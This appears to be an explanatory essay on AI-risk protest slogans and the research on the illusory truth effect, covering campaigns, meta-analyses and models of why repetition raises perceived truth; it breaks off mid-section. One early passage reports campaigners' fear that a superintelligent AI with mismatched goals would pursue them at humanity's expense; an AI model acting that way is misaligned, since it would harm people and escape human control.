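# Slogans, Repetition and the Illusory Truth Effect in AI Risk Campaigns

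## AI risk slogans and why their repetition is questioned

AI risk campaigns warn the public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophe or human extinction, and press for action to prevent it. They began to reach a wide public in 2023, with an open letter and a one-sentence statement. By the autumn of 2026 they had led to marches in London and San Francisco and student walkouts across the United States. Like most campaigns, they depend on slogans, which are short, fixed phrases that people repeat in support of a cause. Examples include "Pause AI" and "If anyone builds it, everyone dies".

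Repetition makes a statement easier to remember, and it also tends to make people judge the statement truer, whether it is true or false. Psychologists call this tendency the illusory truth effect. For instance, someone who has heard a dozen times the false claim that humans use only ten per cent of their brains will probably find it more believable than someone hearing it for the first time. Repetition affects perceived truth, which means how true a person rates a statement, but not whether the statement is true.

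### What the campaigns fear and ask for

The main fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. Morgan (2026), reporting for UnHerd on activists in San Francisco, sets out the usual argument that a powerful system whose goals do not precisely match human values could pursue those goals at humanity's expense, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. Others worry more that people will misuse AI to cause war or disease. Campaigners' demands also vary. Stop AI, a group whose members have chained doors shut at AI companies, wants a permanent international ban on both superintelligence and AI that merely equals human beings at most mental tasks. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an October 2025 statement whose signatories asked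 for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Other groups ask only for a slowdown, or for a pause that every company joins. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, cites a late 2023 survey in which nearly 3,000 AI experts gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI leads to human extinction.

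### Six slogans and their origins

The word "pause" came first, in a March 2023 letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts, including Elon Musk, asked companies to pause further AI development. PauseAI, an international group that began the same year, took the demand as its name, so every reporter who names the group repeats the slogan. A PauseAI protest in London drew a few dozen people in summer 2025, and about 300 were present at the peak of a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google in late February 2026, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Hundreds marched in London again in November. One of them, a 60-year-old identified as Alastair in News' *‘Risk of human extinction’* (2026), repeated the slogan in his own words, telling the reporter, "We need to pause now."

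On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, which most later campaigns draw on. It declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At 22 words it is long for a slogan, but it has a fixed wording that people sign and quote whole. The signatories gave it much of its force. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, as well as the heads of companies that were building the technology, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. They explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice such concerns, and that they wanted to create "common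 knowledge" so that everyone who worried about extinction would know how many experts worried too. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that this preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" is the title of a book that the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. "It" is superintelligence. Just before publication, Yudkowsky conceded to Albergotti, who covers technology for the news site Semafor, that the tone might put some readers off, but said that "someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening". Albergotti thought extinction by this route "probably very unlikely" and complained that there was no way to disprove the book's case. Supporters have since used the title on a web page for a march, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence*,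 where they say of the line, "We are not exaggerating for effect." Visitors can pledge to march, but the pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it, because the organisers think a small march can send the wrong message. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an undated forum post, reports a little over 1,000 pledges when last checked.

Stop AI had put the same fear more bluntly, on a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All" and in a chant, "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". Morgan recounts that the group then elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, in the autumn of 2025 and began to talk about more than extinction. Hall still felt obliged to warn people, but he thought that "when people get too scared they just kind of shut down". So even some people who share the fear doubt that the most alarming slogan is the best one to repeat.

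A close forerunner of the slogan "Stop the AI race" appeared on a chalkboard in September 2025, when Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI who had by then left it, began a 30-day hunger strike outside the San Francisco offices of the AI company Anthropic. The board called on the company to "Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, followed his example outside Google DeepMind in London, and in March 2026 helped organise a march in San Francisco under the shorter wording. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) puts the turnout at nearly 200. The marchers went from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Musk's AI company. Their full demand was much more careful than the slogan. They wanted each laboratory's chief executive to promise publicly to pause work on the most advanced models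 if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) describes joining a second march in July because of the "elegance" of that demand, and adds that a march around the diffuse idea of "AI BAD" would not have attracted him.

The slogan "Pace the frontier" came from the AI companies themselves, which use "frontier" to mean the most capable models at any given time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay entitled *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and activists soon borrowed the phrase. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi observed that Amodei and Altman had both argued for government intervention in pacing the frontier and that the US government had not answered them. He therefore announced a march past OpenAI and Anthropic to City Hall, where marchers would urge San Francisco's elected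 leaders to declare an "AI Emergency" and impose "a full pacing" on work on the most advanced models in the city, including Anthropic's.

"Freeze AI now" is the newest of the six slogans, but it has the oldest wording, which comes from the campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *Freeze AI!*, an article in The Nation adapted from the book *Obsolete*, presents her campaign as the model for a movement against AI. Earlier disarmament campaigns had opposed single weapons with technical and quantitative arguments, which Forsberg thought most people avoided. She expected a simple demand on both countries to do better, and it did. Voters in three districts of western Massachusetts approved a freeze proposition with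 59 percent of the vote, and in June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York.

Irreplaceable, the American group that revived the word, launched in August 2026. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. Its page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, headed "FREEZE AI NOW!", recalls the 1982 march, offers a petition and calls for a walkout on 20 October. In WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*, organisers said the freeze would last until the public had more say over AI, a share in its economic benefits and stronger safety protections, conditions that the slogan leaves out.

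The walkout was widespread but small. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses, and about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI in San Francisco, with signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers". News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports that dozens of students took part at one New York campus. Irreplaceable had planned a larger walkout, at more than 100 colleges, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. Protos, which is hostile to the campaign, stresses that the group pays its organisers and that one of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety.

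Participants meant different things by the slogan in different places. Students at Florida A&M University talked about surveillance and about software that rejects job applicants. In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, an organiser said "we are demanding a freeze on AI" and asked for a state moratorium and limits on data centres. In Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026), the president of the Massachusetts teachers' union used his own slogans, including "Schools, not screens". None of the people these three local stations quoted mentioned extinction, although Irreplaceable lists "existential risks to humans and the planet" among the things its proposed slowdown should prevent.

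### From a signed sentence to a petition page

Extinction is the theme that has spread most widely, and its wording has changed along the way. The 2023 statement called for treating the risk as a priority. The Center for AI Safety announced it to the press under a headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and almost three years later Morgan wrote that the executives who signed it had acknowledged a risk on a par with pandemics or nuclear war. Neither version is quite what they signed, since a person can want a danger treated as a priority without thinking it as large or as likely as another.

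By March 2026, protesters were using the signatures as an argument. Trazzi told reporters at the San Francisco march that he and other researchers were not alone in their warning, because "it's the lab CEOs themselves" who call the risk real, as Futurism quotes him. That autumn Irreplaceable shortened this to "The people building AI say it could kill us all" and printed a set of their statements as proof. The statements vary more than the slogan suggests. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI "might kill everyone". Altman was quoted warning about losing control of the future to AI, and Amodei about the need to slow down. Neither of these last two quotations mentions death, though both men had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

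In London that November, a 24-year-old marcher named Josh warned A News of the "risk of human extinction", close to the signatories' wording three and a half years earlier. Another marcher, Chris, admitted that the claim sounds "very crazy and very science fiction", then appealed to the many experts who make it.

Online, campaigners can spread an identical text much faster. On 3 October 2026 a campaign called Team Human, supported by the Center for AI Safety, enlisted video makers with more than 300 million subscribers between them. The video makers asked their followers to sign a shared statement, which begins "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it" and calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The subscriber total overstates the audience, because not every subscriber watches and people who follow several of the channels are counted more than once. Some of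 those people probably saw the same two sentences several times within days.

People who repeat a slogan do not always believe it. In the comments on *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don't Build It” March*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person reported pledging to march despite disagreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The commenter suspected that the organisers' "we believe" wording would put off many others who oppose building superintelligence. The size of a march is therefore weak evidence of how many people believe its slogans, although passers-by may well take it as strong evidence.

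### Emphasis or exploitation

Someone who follows the news could by now have met the extinction claim on a placard, in a headline, in a video and on a petition page. Some of those encounters offer a new reason to believe it, such as a warning from a researcher inside one of the companies, while others only repeat the words. If the illusory truth effect works on slogans as it does on the plain factual statements that psychologists usually test, repetition alone will make the claim seem a little truer. It is uncertain whether the effect does carry over, partly because some slogans, such as "Pause AI" and "Freeze AI now", are demands, which are neither true nor false.

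Campaigners can reply that a warning is useless if nobody notices or remembers it, and that people who think a danger is urgent can hardly mention it only once. Repeating a claim so that people notice it, remember it or act on it is emphasis, and few would object to it in a fire drill. But the same placard can also lead people to mistake a familiar claim for a true one, whatever its maker intended. This raises the question of when repeating a short claim is legitimate emphasis and when it exploits that tendency.

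It is also unclear whether the ethics of repeating a slogan depend on its truth. Yudkowsky and Soares think their book's title is literally correct. If they are right, a reader who comes to believe it only through familiarity has gained a true belief about a matter of life and death, and some would say that nobody has wronged that reader. If they are wrong, repetition has spread a frightening falsehood. Campaigners have to choose what to repeat before anyone can check whether the claim is true.

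## What the illusory truth effect is and how large it is

Psychologists nearly always study the illusory truth effect with some version of one experiment. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) describe its usual form in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. In an exposure phase, people read or hear a list of statements, normally trivia. Immediately or up to several months later, they judge how true each statement is in a second list, about half of it old and half new. Some researchers ask for "true" or "false", while others ask for a number on a scale. The effect is the difference between the average ratings of the old and new statements.

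Researchers choose plausible trivia that few people know, because otherwise the ratings would mostly reflect knowledge. During the exposure phase, they often ask participants to rate how interesting each statement is, which keeps participants reading without drawing attention to truth. Careful researchers also rotate the lists, so that a statement that is old for one participant is new for another. If participants still rate the old statements as truer, the reason cannot be that those statements were more believable to begin with.

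### The first experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first reported the effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, college students rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts was true or false. Some statements were repeated across sessions and others were not. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and one false statement was that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials (it is a rodent).

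Ratings of the repeated statements rose over the sessions, whether the statements were true or false. Ratings of the unrepeated statements did not change, which suggests that students had not simply become more generous or more bored as the weeks went by. Either change should have shifted their ratings of all the statements together.

### The average across 182 studies

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies from 99 articles and other documents dated between 1977 and 2025. The studies had 31,184 participants and supplied 366 effect sizes, since many included more than one condition. The average effect size was g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), smaller than the best-known earlier figure of 0.53, which a 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies found for the same comparison between repeated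 and new statements.

Hedges' g is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how widely they spread around the average. Because small samples tend to exaggerate effects, it also includes a reduction of about 4% for a study with 20 participants and under 1% for a study with 100.

The effect size is easier to interpret as the chance that a randomly drawn rating of a repeated statement is higher than a randomly drawn rating of a new one. If repetition had no effect, that chance would be 50%. A g of 0.37 raises it to about 60%, assuming both sets of ratings are normally distributed with the same spread. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 58% and 62%.

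We cannot tell from the average how many people changed their minds. Ratings could rise because a few people raised theirs a lot or because many raised theirs slightly, and someone who goes from "probably false" to "possibly true" has not come to believe the statement. Ye and colleagues left out studies that measured agreement or belief instead of truth, and studies in which people encountered a statement more than once before the test. Their figure therefore describes the effect of a single earlier encounter on perceived truth.

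The effect also varies a great deal. Ye and colleagues' estimates imply a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. Some conditions produced a much stronger effect than 0.37, and others produced none or even a reversal. Differences in study design accounted for about 37% of the variation between studies. The most important were the type of statement (headlines showed a weaker effect than trivia) and what people did with the statements or learned about them at the initial exposure. Some of the remaining variation may be an artefact of measuring the effect in standard deviations, because studies with more scattered ratings produce smaller values of g even when the raw difference is the same.

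### Correcting for studies that are missing

Ye and colleagues had good reason to suspect that the published studies were unrepresentative. Henderson and her co-authors compiled a catalogue in which 96% of studies reported a statistically significant effect. Small studies should fairly often fail to detect a real but modest effect, so such a high rate suggests that some nonsignificant results were never published.

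If journals and researchers favour significant results, the average published effect will be distorted, because a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. A study's standard error measures how far its result is likely to stray from the truth by chance, and it is usually larger in small studies. A study with a standard error of 0.05 reaches significance with an effect of about 0.10, while one with a standard error of 0.20 needs an effect of about 0.39. The small studies that get published will therefore mostly be those that overestimated the effect.

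A funnel plot, which graphs each effect size against its precision, can reveal the problem. Without bias, the imprecise results should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Ye and colleagues found the imprecise results crowded on the high side, with few weak or negative ones, and a statistical test confirmed that the plot was lopsided.

They then used a correction called PEESE, short for precision-effect estimate with standard error. It fits a curve through all the results:

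effect size = a + b × (standard error)²

The value of b measures how much effects grow as studies become less precise. The value of a is the corrected estimate, which is the effect the curve predicts for a study with a standard error of zero, meaning one so large that chance plays no part in it. The standard error is squared because selection hardly affects very precise studies, which nearly always detect a real effect and so get published anyway, but it increasingly inflates the effects in less precise studies. Squaring produces a curve that is almost flat at first and then steeper.

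The method corrects for any tendency of smaller studies to show larger effects, but small studies could also differ in ways that actually strengthen the effect. Ye and colleagues warn that the correction becomes less accurate when results vary widely, as these do.

Henderson and colleagues had a more basic objection to averaging this literature. They had planned an updated meta-analysis but gave it up when a trial run showed how many papers omitted the numbers it would need. The 2010 meta-analysis had the same problem, lacking standard deviations for 23 of its 51 studies, and filled the gaps with estimates from the others. Henderson and colleagues argued that researchers who report their standard deviations may also measure more carefully, so borrowing their figures would make the effects in other studies look too large. They concluded that a valid meta-analysis of the whole literature was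 impossible.

Ye and colleagues had to estimate standard deviations for 136 of the 366 effect sizes. For 282, they had to estimate the correlation between ratings of old and new statements, which affects the standard error and therefore the PEESE correction. When they repeated the analysis with the lowest and highest values reported in other studies, the average effect ranged only from 0.35 to 0.44. The effect is therefore fairly robust to these estimates, although the studies with missing numbers could still have been unusual in some other way.

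Study quality is another concern. Ye and colleagues rated only 43 of the 182 studies as having a low risk of bias, mostly because the other researchers had not publicly registered their plans in advance. But the effect was not reliably different in those 43. The evidence makes it very likely that the effect is real and modest, though the estimate of 0.37 is unlikely to be accurate to the second decimal place.

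### True, false and unverifiable statements

The table shows the averages that Ye and colleagues found for different kinds of statements and different delays between the initial exposure and the test.

| Group | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 83 |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 81 |
| Unverifiable statements | 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.49 | 12 |
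| Test straight after exposure | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 | 135 |
| Test within a day | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 | 138 |
| Test two days to a week later | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.50 | 47 |
| Test more than a week later | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 41 |

Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between true, false and unverifiable statements when they held the other features of the studies constant. True statements seem to gain more from repetition than false ones in the raw averages, but those averages don't account for other differences between the studies. The mix of true and false statements in an experiment also made no difference. This agrees with what Hasher and her colleagues found in 1977.

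Repetition would also be expected to have a similar effect on true and false statements when people do not know the answers. Someone who has no idea whether the capybara is a marsupial cannot believe a statement about it more readily because the statement is true. Repetition therefore does not help people tell true claims from false ones, and an advocate can expect about as much from repeating a false claim as a true one. The evidence is thinnest for unverifiable statements, including opinions and meaningless sentences, which supplied only 12 effect sizes.

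### How long the effect lasts

The size of the effect has no simple relationship with delay. After adjustment for other features, the effect was smaller in tests on the same day than in tests later in the same week, but tests after more than a week did not differ reliably from same-day tests. Ye and colleagues suspect that delay interacts with other parts of the design, such as the task people do at the initial exposure, and that comparing studies cannot easily separate these influences.

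In *The trajectory of truth* (2021), Henderson, Simons and Barr measured the effect immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, all within one study. Repeated statements had a higher average truth rating overall than new ones, 4.52 against 4.14. The effect was present at every delay but shrank as the delay grew. Because the rest of the procedure stayed the same, this is better evidence about delay than the comparison between different studies.

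### What further repetitions add

Most people who see a campaign's slogan see it more than once. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested the effect of many exposures, since almost all earlier studies had used three or fewer. They recruited Americans online and had them rate how interesting trivia statements were. A week later, the participants rated the truth of those statements and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

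In their larger test, participants had seen each old statement 1, 9, 18 or 27 times. New statements had an average rating of 3.64. The average was 4.26 for statements seen once, 4.78 for those seen nine times, 4.72 after 18 exposures and 4.87 after 27. The first exposure therefore added 0.62 points, about half of the total gain, while the next eight added 0.52 and the last eighteen added 0.09.

Hassan and Barber found that a logarithmic curve fit the ratings better than a straight line. On such a curve, each doubling of the number of exposures adds roughly the same amount, so going from 10 to 20 raises ratings about as much as going from 1 to 2. They point out that ratings could in theory keep rising forever, since a logarithmic curve has no ceiling, although the gains soon become too small to matter. The differences beyond nine exposures were not statistically significant, so their data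 don't show whether ratings keep rising slowly or stop.

The samples were small. Of the 151 people who agreed to join the 27-exposure experiment, 57 remained in the final analysis, and those who stayed had spent more than an hour on the first session. The researchers used only true statements because they did not want to leave anyone with false beliefs. The curve nevertheless has the same shape as those in their other experiment, which used up to nine exposures, and in two earlier studies by other teams.

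An important exception is an experiment by Koch and Zerback that Hassan and Barber describe. People read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, in which the claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition seemed to make the claim more believable, but it also led readers to suspect that someone was trying to persuade them and to trust the speaker less, which brought their ratings back down. Laboratory trivia doesn't arouse this suspicion, so the smooth curve from 1 to 27 exposures probably shows the effect of repetition when people aren't suspicious of it.

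### Whether knowledge protects people

Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition made statements seem truer even when participants knew better. Psychologists had assumed for decades that the effect works only when people are unsure of the answer. The experiment included statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. The researchers judged what participants knew partly from earlier data about common knowledge and partly from a quiz after the experiment.

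To explain this, Fazio and colleagues compared two mathematical models of how someone decides whether to answer "true" or "false". Both models include processing fluency, the felt ease with which a person reads or understands a statement, which tends to increase with repetition. F is the probability that a person answers "true" because the statement feels easy, K is the probability that they recall the relevant fact, and G is the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. In the fluency-first model, people consult their memory only if the feeling of ease has not already decided the matter. In the knowledge-first model, they go by ease only if memory fails them. The probability that someone wrongly accepts a false statement is then:

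- Fluency-first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G
- Knowledge-first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Suppose a person has a 90% chance of recalling the fact that exposes a false statement, and guesses "true" half the time when neither knowledge nor ease gives an answer. If repetition raises F from 10% to 20%, the chance of accepting the falsehood rises from 14.5% to 24% under the fluency-first model, but only from 5.5% to 6% under the knowledge-first model. The models' predictions therefore differ most for statements that people firmly know to be false. The 2015 data fitted the fluency-first model better, and Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes rely on ease even when they know better.

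*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (December 2025) disputes this conclusion. The researchers found a flaw in the original knowledge-first model. Answering "true" because a statement feels easy and answering "true" as a guess look identical in the data, so many different combinations of F and G always fit equally well. They also doubted that people recall a fact as readily when they read a false statement as when they read a true one, because a false statement is a poorer reminder and the reader still has to notice the contradiction. They revised the models and applied them to seven existing datasets. The two models now did about equally well, so the older experiments could not show which was better.

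They then designed an experiment that could. They wrote 120 sets of three statements, each with a true version, a plausible false version and a version so implausible that hardly anyone would accept it. The 198 participants rated some of the statements for interest and later judged a longer list as true or false. Repetition increased "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible false ones and 0.17 for implausible ones. These are standard deviations of the differences between each person's answers to repeated and new statements, so the figures are not directly comparable with the g of 0.37 in the meta-analysis. The knowledge-first model fitted this pattern well and the fluency-first model fitted it badly.

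A further experiment with 126 students in Freiburg gave less clear results. Before each statement, the students read either a helpful hint or an irrelevant sentence. For example, before judging whether a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, a student might read that helicopters need fuel while gliders do not. Repetition reliably increased "true" answers for true statements but not for false ones. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though its fit was poor by the researchers' own test. The helpful hints did not make the effect smaller, which counts somewhat against the idea that accessible knowledge limits the effect of repetition.

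Although the titles of their papers suggest more disagreement, both sides found that repetition can increase belief in statements that contradict what people know. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) list several other studies with the same result. The newer experiments provide good evidence that firm knowledge reduces the effect. But people should not count on knowledge to protect them completely, especially as Mattavelli and colleagues also note that people tend to underestimate how much repetition sways their own judgments of truth.

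### Extremely implausible statements

Researchers disagree about whether repetition makes a claim more believable when almost everyone finds it absurd. Ye and colleagues write that repetition does not reliably increase the perceived truth of extremely implausible statements, citing a 2019 study by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook. Hassan and Barber cite the same study as evidence that the effect occurs even for claims such as "The earth is a perfect square".

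Part of the difficulty is probably the rating scale. A person who is unsure about a piece of trivia might rate it 3 out of 6 at first and 4 after a repetition. A person who is certain that the earth is not a square will choose 1 both times, even if repetition has made the idea feel slightly less ridiculous. Only the few people who have some doubt can give a higher rating, so the average rises by a tiny amount that one experiment may detect and another may miss. The December 2025 experiment fits this account, since ratings of implausible statements rose by 0.17, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.31 that only just excludes zero.

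Whether a claim seems extremely implausible depends on what a person already believes. Nearly everyone is almost certain that the earth is not square, but people differ widely over whether AI could cause human extinction. Repeating a slogan about extinction may therefore make it slightly more believable to a listener who is unsure, but have almost no effect on one who thinks the idea absurd.

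## Why repetition makes a claim seem true

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for the illusory truth effect. According to the fluency account, repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take the feeling of ease as a sign of truth. According to the referential account, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement. Both accounts could be partly right.

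Repetition may also lead to belief in a simpler way, when someone remembers having heard a statement before and reasons that there must be some truth in it. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because repetition makes statements seem truer even to people who do not recognise them, as Reber and Unkelbach (2010) point out in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*.

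### Ease as a sign of truth

According to the fluency account, a statement is easier to read and understand after the first reading. Readers notice this ease but cannot reliably tell where it comes from, since clear type and an earlier encounter produce much the same feeling. When asked whether the statement is true, they count the ease in its favour. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, argues that people also judge beauty partly by how easily they process what they are judging.

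If repetition makes a statement seem truer by making it easier to process, anything else that makes it easier to process should have the same effect. Reber and Schwarz tested this in 1999 by showing people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that contrasted strongly or moderately with the background. People answered "true" more often when the contrast was strong. Other researchers found that people thought an aphorism more accurate when it rhymed, as in "Birds of a feather flock together", than when it ended in "flock conjointly". Hassan and Barber cite similar evidence about speech that is easy to understand.

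These other sources of ease are less dependable than repetition. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* notes that experiments with visual contrast have had mixed results. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment in which decorative pictures, which should have made statements easier to process, had no effect on judgments of truth. Participants relied entirely on whether the source was an expert, a layperson or unknown. People probably rely less on a feeling of ease when they have a better clue to whether a statement is true.

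Repetition can make a claim seem true even when people have been told it is false. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which Begg and colleagues played people statements in a man's voice and a woman's voice, and told them that everything one of the voices said was false. Later, they still judged the statements from that voice true more often than statements they had never heard. They had probably forgotten which voice said what, but the statements still felt familiar.

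People usually take ease of reading as a sign that a statement is true, but they can learn to take it as a sign that the statement is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) first showed participants statements they already knew to be true or false, such as "A day has 24 hours" and "Aluminium is heavier than gold". For one group the true statements were easy to read and the false ones hard, and for another group the pairing was reversed. Both groups then judged statements they knew nothing about. The first group tended to think the easy statements were true, as usual, but the second tended to think the hard ones were true. People who had learned that clearly printed statements were false also went on to treat repeated statements as false.

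Unkelbach concluded that people normally trust statements that are easy to process because, in everyday life, such statements have mostly been true. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* supports the idea that people learn what this ease means. Repeated information seemed more fake than new information in that study. It should have seemed less fake if ease simply gave people a pleasant feeling that improved their opinion of everything.

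The explanation also assumes that true statements feel easier than false ones. *Truth feels easy* reports five experiments, with 712 participants in total, that tested this assumption. Participants found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. When they did not know whether the statements were true, they noticed no difference in ease. Ease therefore goes with what people already believe, so someone with many false beliefs would learn to trust ease as readily as someone with few.

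### Links in memory

The referential account, which Unkelbach and Rom proposed in 2017, starts with what a person already associates with the parts of a statement. *The illusory certainty* gives the example "The California Condor is the world's largest bird of prey." Many people know that condors are large birds and that California has large birds of prey. These memories fit together, so the statement seems plausible even to people who don't know which bird is the largest. The same claim about the California sparrow hawk fits less well with what people remember.

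According to the referential account, repeating a statement reactivates the same memories and strengthens the connections between them. The parts of the statement then fit together more coherently, which the person takes as a sign of truth. Ye and colleagues explain that this coherence also makes the statement easier to retrieve and process. Because the referential account can explain some of this ease, it is hard to test against the fluency account.

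### Evidence that separates the accounts

Pillai and Fazio, in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, showed 262 people news headlines three times, either in identical words or in the different words of several news outlets. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average truth rating was 3.64 for new headlines, 3.84 for headlines repeated word for word and 3.81 for paraphrased ones. This counts against the idea that the ease of perceiving the words matters most. But it does not distinguish the referential account from a fluency account based on ease of understanding, since both predict that paraphrase will work about as well as exact repetition.

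The effects of contrast and rhyme favour the fluency account, because darker print does not strengthen any link between Osorno and Chile. Unkelbach's reversal also favours it, because the reversal is hard to explain if strong links in memory simply make a statement seem true. Against the fluency account, Ye and colleagues cite an argument by Udry and Barber that repetition works only if the statement keeps its meaning, so ease in processing the individual words is evidently not enough. If two statements mention the same things but relate them in inconsistent ways, the first does not make the second seem truer. For instance, hearing that condors hunt sparrow hawks should not make people more likely to think that sparrow hawks hunt condors.

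*Illusory implications* presents a result that neither kind of ease readily explains. Participants read statements in passing, such as the claim that the Tour de France has been held every year since 1903. Later they judged related statements they had not seen, such as that the race continued during the world wars. Their ratings of these new statements rose or fell according to what the earlier statements implied, whereas ease should only have raised them. The researchers concluded that people tend to believe what they read by default, even when they pay little attention to whether it is true.

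Philosophy Talk's *Say it Enough, They’ll Believe It* treats the idea that mere repetition could create a belief as so strange that it seems easier to deny that the result is belief at all. A higher rating could indeed reflect something weaker, such as a vague sense of familiarity. But the participants in the Tour de France experiment seem to have drawn conclusions, which people do not usually do from a sense of familiarity.

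### Whether ease is a reason to believe

Whether people should trust ease is a separate question from why they do. Reber and Unkelbach approach it through reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They set a low standard, under which ease justifies belief if relying on it gives the right answer more than half the time.

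They then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how likely an easy statement is to be true:

P(true given easy) = P(easy given true) × P(true) ÷ [P(easy given true) × P(true) + P(easy given false) × P(false)]

They consider only statements that a person has met before, and assume that an earlier encounter makes true and false statements equally easy to process. P(easy given true) and P(easy given false) are then equal and cancel out, leaving P(true). So the probability that an easy statement is true is the proportion of true statements among those the person has met. If most of them are true, ease is a reliable sign of truth.

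Reber and Unkelbach describe a person who has come across 100 statements, 90 of them true, and judges 60% of the 100 to be true because they feel easy to process. The 60% is close to what Unkelbach and Stahl found in an experiment with 71 students. This person accepts 54 true statements and rejects 4 false ones, so 58% of the judgments are right. If only 10 of the 100 statements had been true, 42% would have been right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

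The argument is weaker than it first appears, because ease is equally common among true and false statements and so can't help a person tell them apart. It shows only that the person has met a statement before. Someone who accepted all 100 statements without consulting any feeling would be right 90% of the time, and that reliability comes entirely from the honesty and competence of whoever made the statements.

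A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's article considered all possible statements, including those nobody has made. Suppose that one possible statement in 1,000 is true, and that a third of the true statements feel easy but only one in 1,000 of the false ones do. The chance that an easy statement is true is about 25%. Ease has raised the probability 250-fold, but the statement is still probably false. Reber and Unkelbach reply that people only have to judge the statements they actually meet. Even so, the calculation shows that ease can be strong evidence for a claim and still not justify believing it.

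Reber and Unkelbach support the assumption that most statements people meet are true by pointing out that a fact has one true version and countless false ones. People who state the height of the Great Pyramid correctly will all give the same figure, while those who get it wrong will give many different ones, so the correct figure should come up most often. Speakers also usually say what they think is true. The pyramid argument does not help much with predictions, because nobody can yet look up whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and people can agree on a wrong forecast as uniformly as on a correct one.

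Reber and Unkelbach also make an exception for advertising and political campaigns, where people repeat claims to persuade. They say that campaigners "use—or abuse" the public's tendency to trust what feels easy. Whether this wrongs the listener is a separate question from whether the listener reasons well.

### A model in which the effect is rational

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui argue in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* that believing a statement more when it is repeated can be a sensible response to a source that is usually truthful but sometimes makes errors. In their model, a source draws statements from a stock of possible true and false ones. The source's credibility, α, measures how much more likely the source is to pick any particular true statement than any particular false one.

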